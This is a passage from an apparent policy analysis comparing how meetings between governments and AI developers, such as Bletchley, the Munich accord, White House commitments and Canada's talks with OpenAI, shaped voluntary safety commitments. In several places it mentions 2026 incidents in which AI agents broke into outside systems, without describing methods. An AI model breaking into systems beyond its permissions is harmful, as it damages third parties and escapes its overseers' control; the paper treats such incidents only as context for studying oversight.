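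A small meeting also doesn't guarantee a promise of access. Harris's meeting with four chief executives on 4 May 2023 produced no known promise of this kind. Sunak's funded testing team and specific request may have mattered more than how few people attended.

Canada's talks with OpenAI suggest that having few participants helps in a more limited way, because the wording has to suit only one company. But the shooting also gave OpenAI a stronger reason to agree than the 20 companies in the Munich accord had.

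The effect of attendance is harder to isolate. The two White House cases differ in how they treat present harms, although critics such as unions and civil rights groups were missing from the main meeting in both. The 2023 commitments cover bias, privacy and the protection of children, while the four layers of the 2026 accord do not mention bias, deepfakes or jobs. Attendance at the main meetings cannot explain this difference, and a better explanation is what the two administrations wanted. Biden had also met critics separately a month before the 2023 text came out, so they may have influenced it without attending the main meeting.

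The format at Bletchley changed between the two days. On the first day, academics and civil society groups sat with companies and officials, and participants discussed a possible pause in some frontier development. On the second, a smaller group agreed only to general language on testing. The critics' presence may have encouraged bolder ideas on the first day. It may also have helped that nobody at the roundtables had to sign anything, since people are usually more willing to discuss bold proposals that do not bind them.

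Inviting critics does not by itself make the result firmer. Unions, civil rights lawyers and researchers attended the Senate forums, and the roadmap still stayed on level 2. The senators who wrote it had to find a position that both parties could accept, and a different guest list would not have changed that.

### Breadth of the agenda and drafting

A narrow agenda should help because participants can discuss what to do instead of which danger matters most. The best comparison is between two sets of commitments made under the Biden White House. Those of 2023 covered topics from biological weapons to climate change, while those of September 2024 dealt only with image-based sexual abuse. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted both. Much of the 2023 text consists of general aims, but the 2024 text includes a specific action, removing nude images from training data.

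Yet both reach only level 3, and the more precise wording may not be due to the narrow agenda. Officials had gained fourteen months of experience by then, and they had divided the tasks among different kinds of companies. They could have divided them under a wide agenda too, for example by giving cloud companies one list of duties and model developers another. The Munich accord was just as narrow but much vaguer, which is further evidence that a single subject does not ensure a precise promise.

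The Munich accord is more useful for judging how much it matters who drafts the text. Adobe, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted both the accord and the White House commitments on sexual images, which were also voluntary and appeared the same year. Companies seem to have written the accord, whereas the White House brokered the commitments. The accord is vaguer, although both contain escape clauses.

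The two texts differ in more than who drafted them. About four times as many companies signed the Munich accord as made the promises about developing models. Political speech is also harder to define than nudity, and a company that deletes a genuine recording of a candidate may cause the harm it wanted to prevent, so careful officials might have chosen loose wording too.

Meta refused to sign the European code, which independent experts had drafted, and a year later its chief executive reportedly drafted the American accord. The code leaves companies less freedom over outside checks than the accord does. Companies probably do write easier rules for themselves, but the EU's experts could also be more demanding because an existing law backed them. A voluntary text by the same 13 experts would be a fairer comparison with the accord.

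### Follow-up

Of all the features, follow-up has the best evidence, because two governments each met the same companies twice about the same promises, and little else had time to change between meetings. OpenAI sent its letter to the Canadian ministers on 26 February 2026, and after Altman's video call with Evan Solomon on 4 March, the company had also agreed to review old cases and write a report. In the United States, the six companies signed the accord without dates in September and accepted dates for all four layers in December.

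In both cases, the later meeting added something outsiders could look for. The effect is modest but useful, and any host could try to reproduce it with little effort. Solomon sent a vague answer back for more detail, which a host who never plans to see the guests again cannot do.

The companies may have intended to add these details anyway. OpenAI wrote its letter within two days of the first meeting and might have completed the plan without being asked. Amodei and Zuckerberg both said in September that the accord was only a beginning. Ruling this out would require the companies' internal plans from before the second meeting, none of which have become public.

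A deadline is much weaker when no official is responsible for following it up. Several companies apparently hurried to meet the Seoul deadline by publishing frameworks that nobody in government then had the job of reading. The December meeting in Washington avoided part of this problem because the same task force can ask the companies about their progress, though it has not published a plan to do so.

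The two White House texts support a similar conclusion, but less firmly. Five of the six companies in the accord had also accepted the 2023 commitments, which had no scheduled review. Wang and colleagues call the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key flaw in the design of those commitments. However, the accord followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, and the companies were asking for more oversight. They might have accepted dates in 2023 too if something comparable had just happened.

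### Other causes of the same results

A host may choose a meeting's format based on what participants are already willing to do, so a successful meeting doesn't show that its format worked. Suppose a minister learns by telephone that three developers will share their models and a fourth will refuse. If she invites only the three and they agree, the small meeting will look effective, but a larger one with the same three willing companies might have gone equally well. In two real cases, most of the work came before the public event. Biden announced the 2023 commitments before he met the companies in July, and the executives had Zuckerberg's draft before they had lunch with Trump.

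Companies tend to sign commitments to do what they already do, so compliance with any voluntary text in the table is weak evidence that the text changed their conduct. The six-month reports that Wang and colleagues recommend would help, but readers would still be relying on each company's own account of what it would have done without the commitment.

It would be better to compare signatories with other companies, as the chemical studies did, but that is difficult in this industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries nearly all firms usually join such programmes at the same time, which leaves researchers with no good comparison group. Almost every leading American developer has signed at least one pledge. The main Chinese developers that did not sign the Seoul pledge work under different laws, so a difference in their behaviour could have many causes.

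The threat of regulation and the memory of a recent disaster also push companies to agree. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe regulators in Japan and Europe who use the prospect of stricter rules to persuade firms to join voluntary pollution programmes, and they cite Responsible Care as a programme that followed a disaster. OpenAI faced both pressures in Canada, where a minister threatened, two weeks after a mass shooting, to legislate. The companies at the 2026 White House lunch had already had serious incidents, although the president opposed new restrictions. By contrast, the Munich accord came before most of the elections it was meant to protect, and the signatories gave themselves a great deal of freedom.

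The Downing Street meeting is an exception to this pattern. Sunak obtained a valuable promise even though there had been no recent disaster and his government favoured light regulation. This is therefore the best evidence that a small meeting with a precise request can achieve something without much pressure, but the companies may have agreed partly to keep British regulation light.

The EU and US responses to the 2026 attacks by AI agents can be compared because both involved the same two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and largely the same events. The EU's AI Office reportedly judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be inadequate and used its legal powers to demand more. The White House got each company to promise to hire an auditor, who reports to the company's own board. Legal power explains this difference more convincingly than the size of a meeting or its guest list,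 because the host of a voluntary meeting cannot require companies to answer. But the AI Office has not published what it received, so it is too early to say that its demands have made any model safer.

Finally, the table can include only what became public, and official statements can leave out the main result, as the one from Downing Street did. A company might privately agree to delay a model by a month and do so, but never tell anyone because the delay would reveal a weakness in its safeguards. The meeting would then appear in the record as a level 1 discussion, or not at all. Closed meetings could therefore be more productive than they look, but they could equally produce private assurances that companies later ignore without the public finding out.
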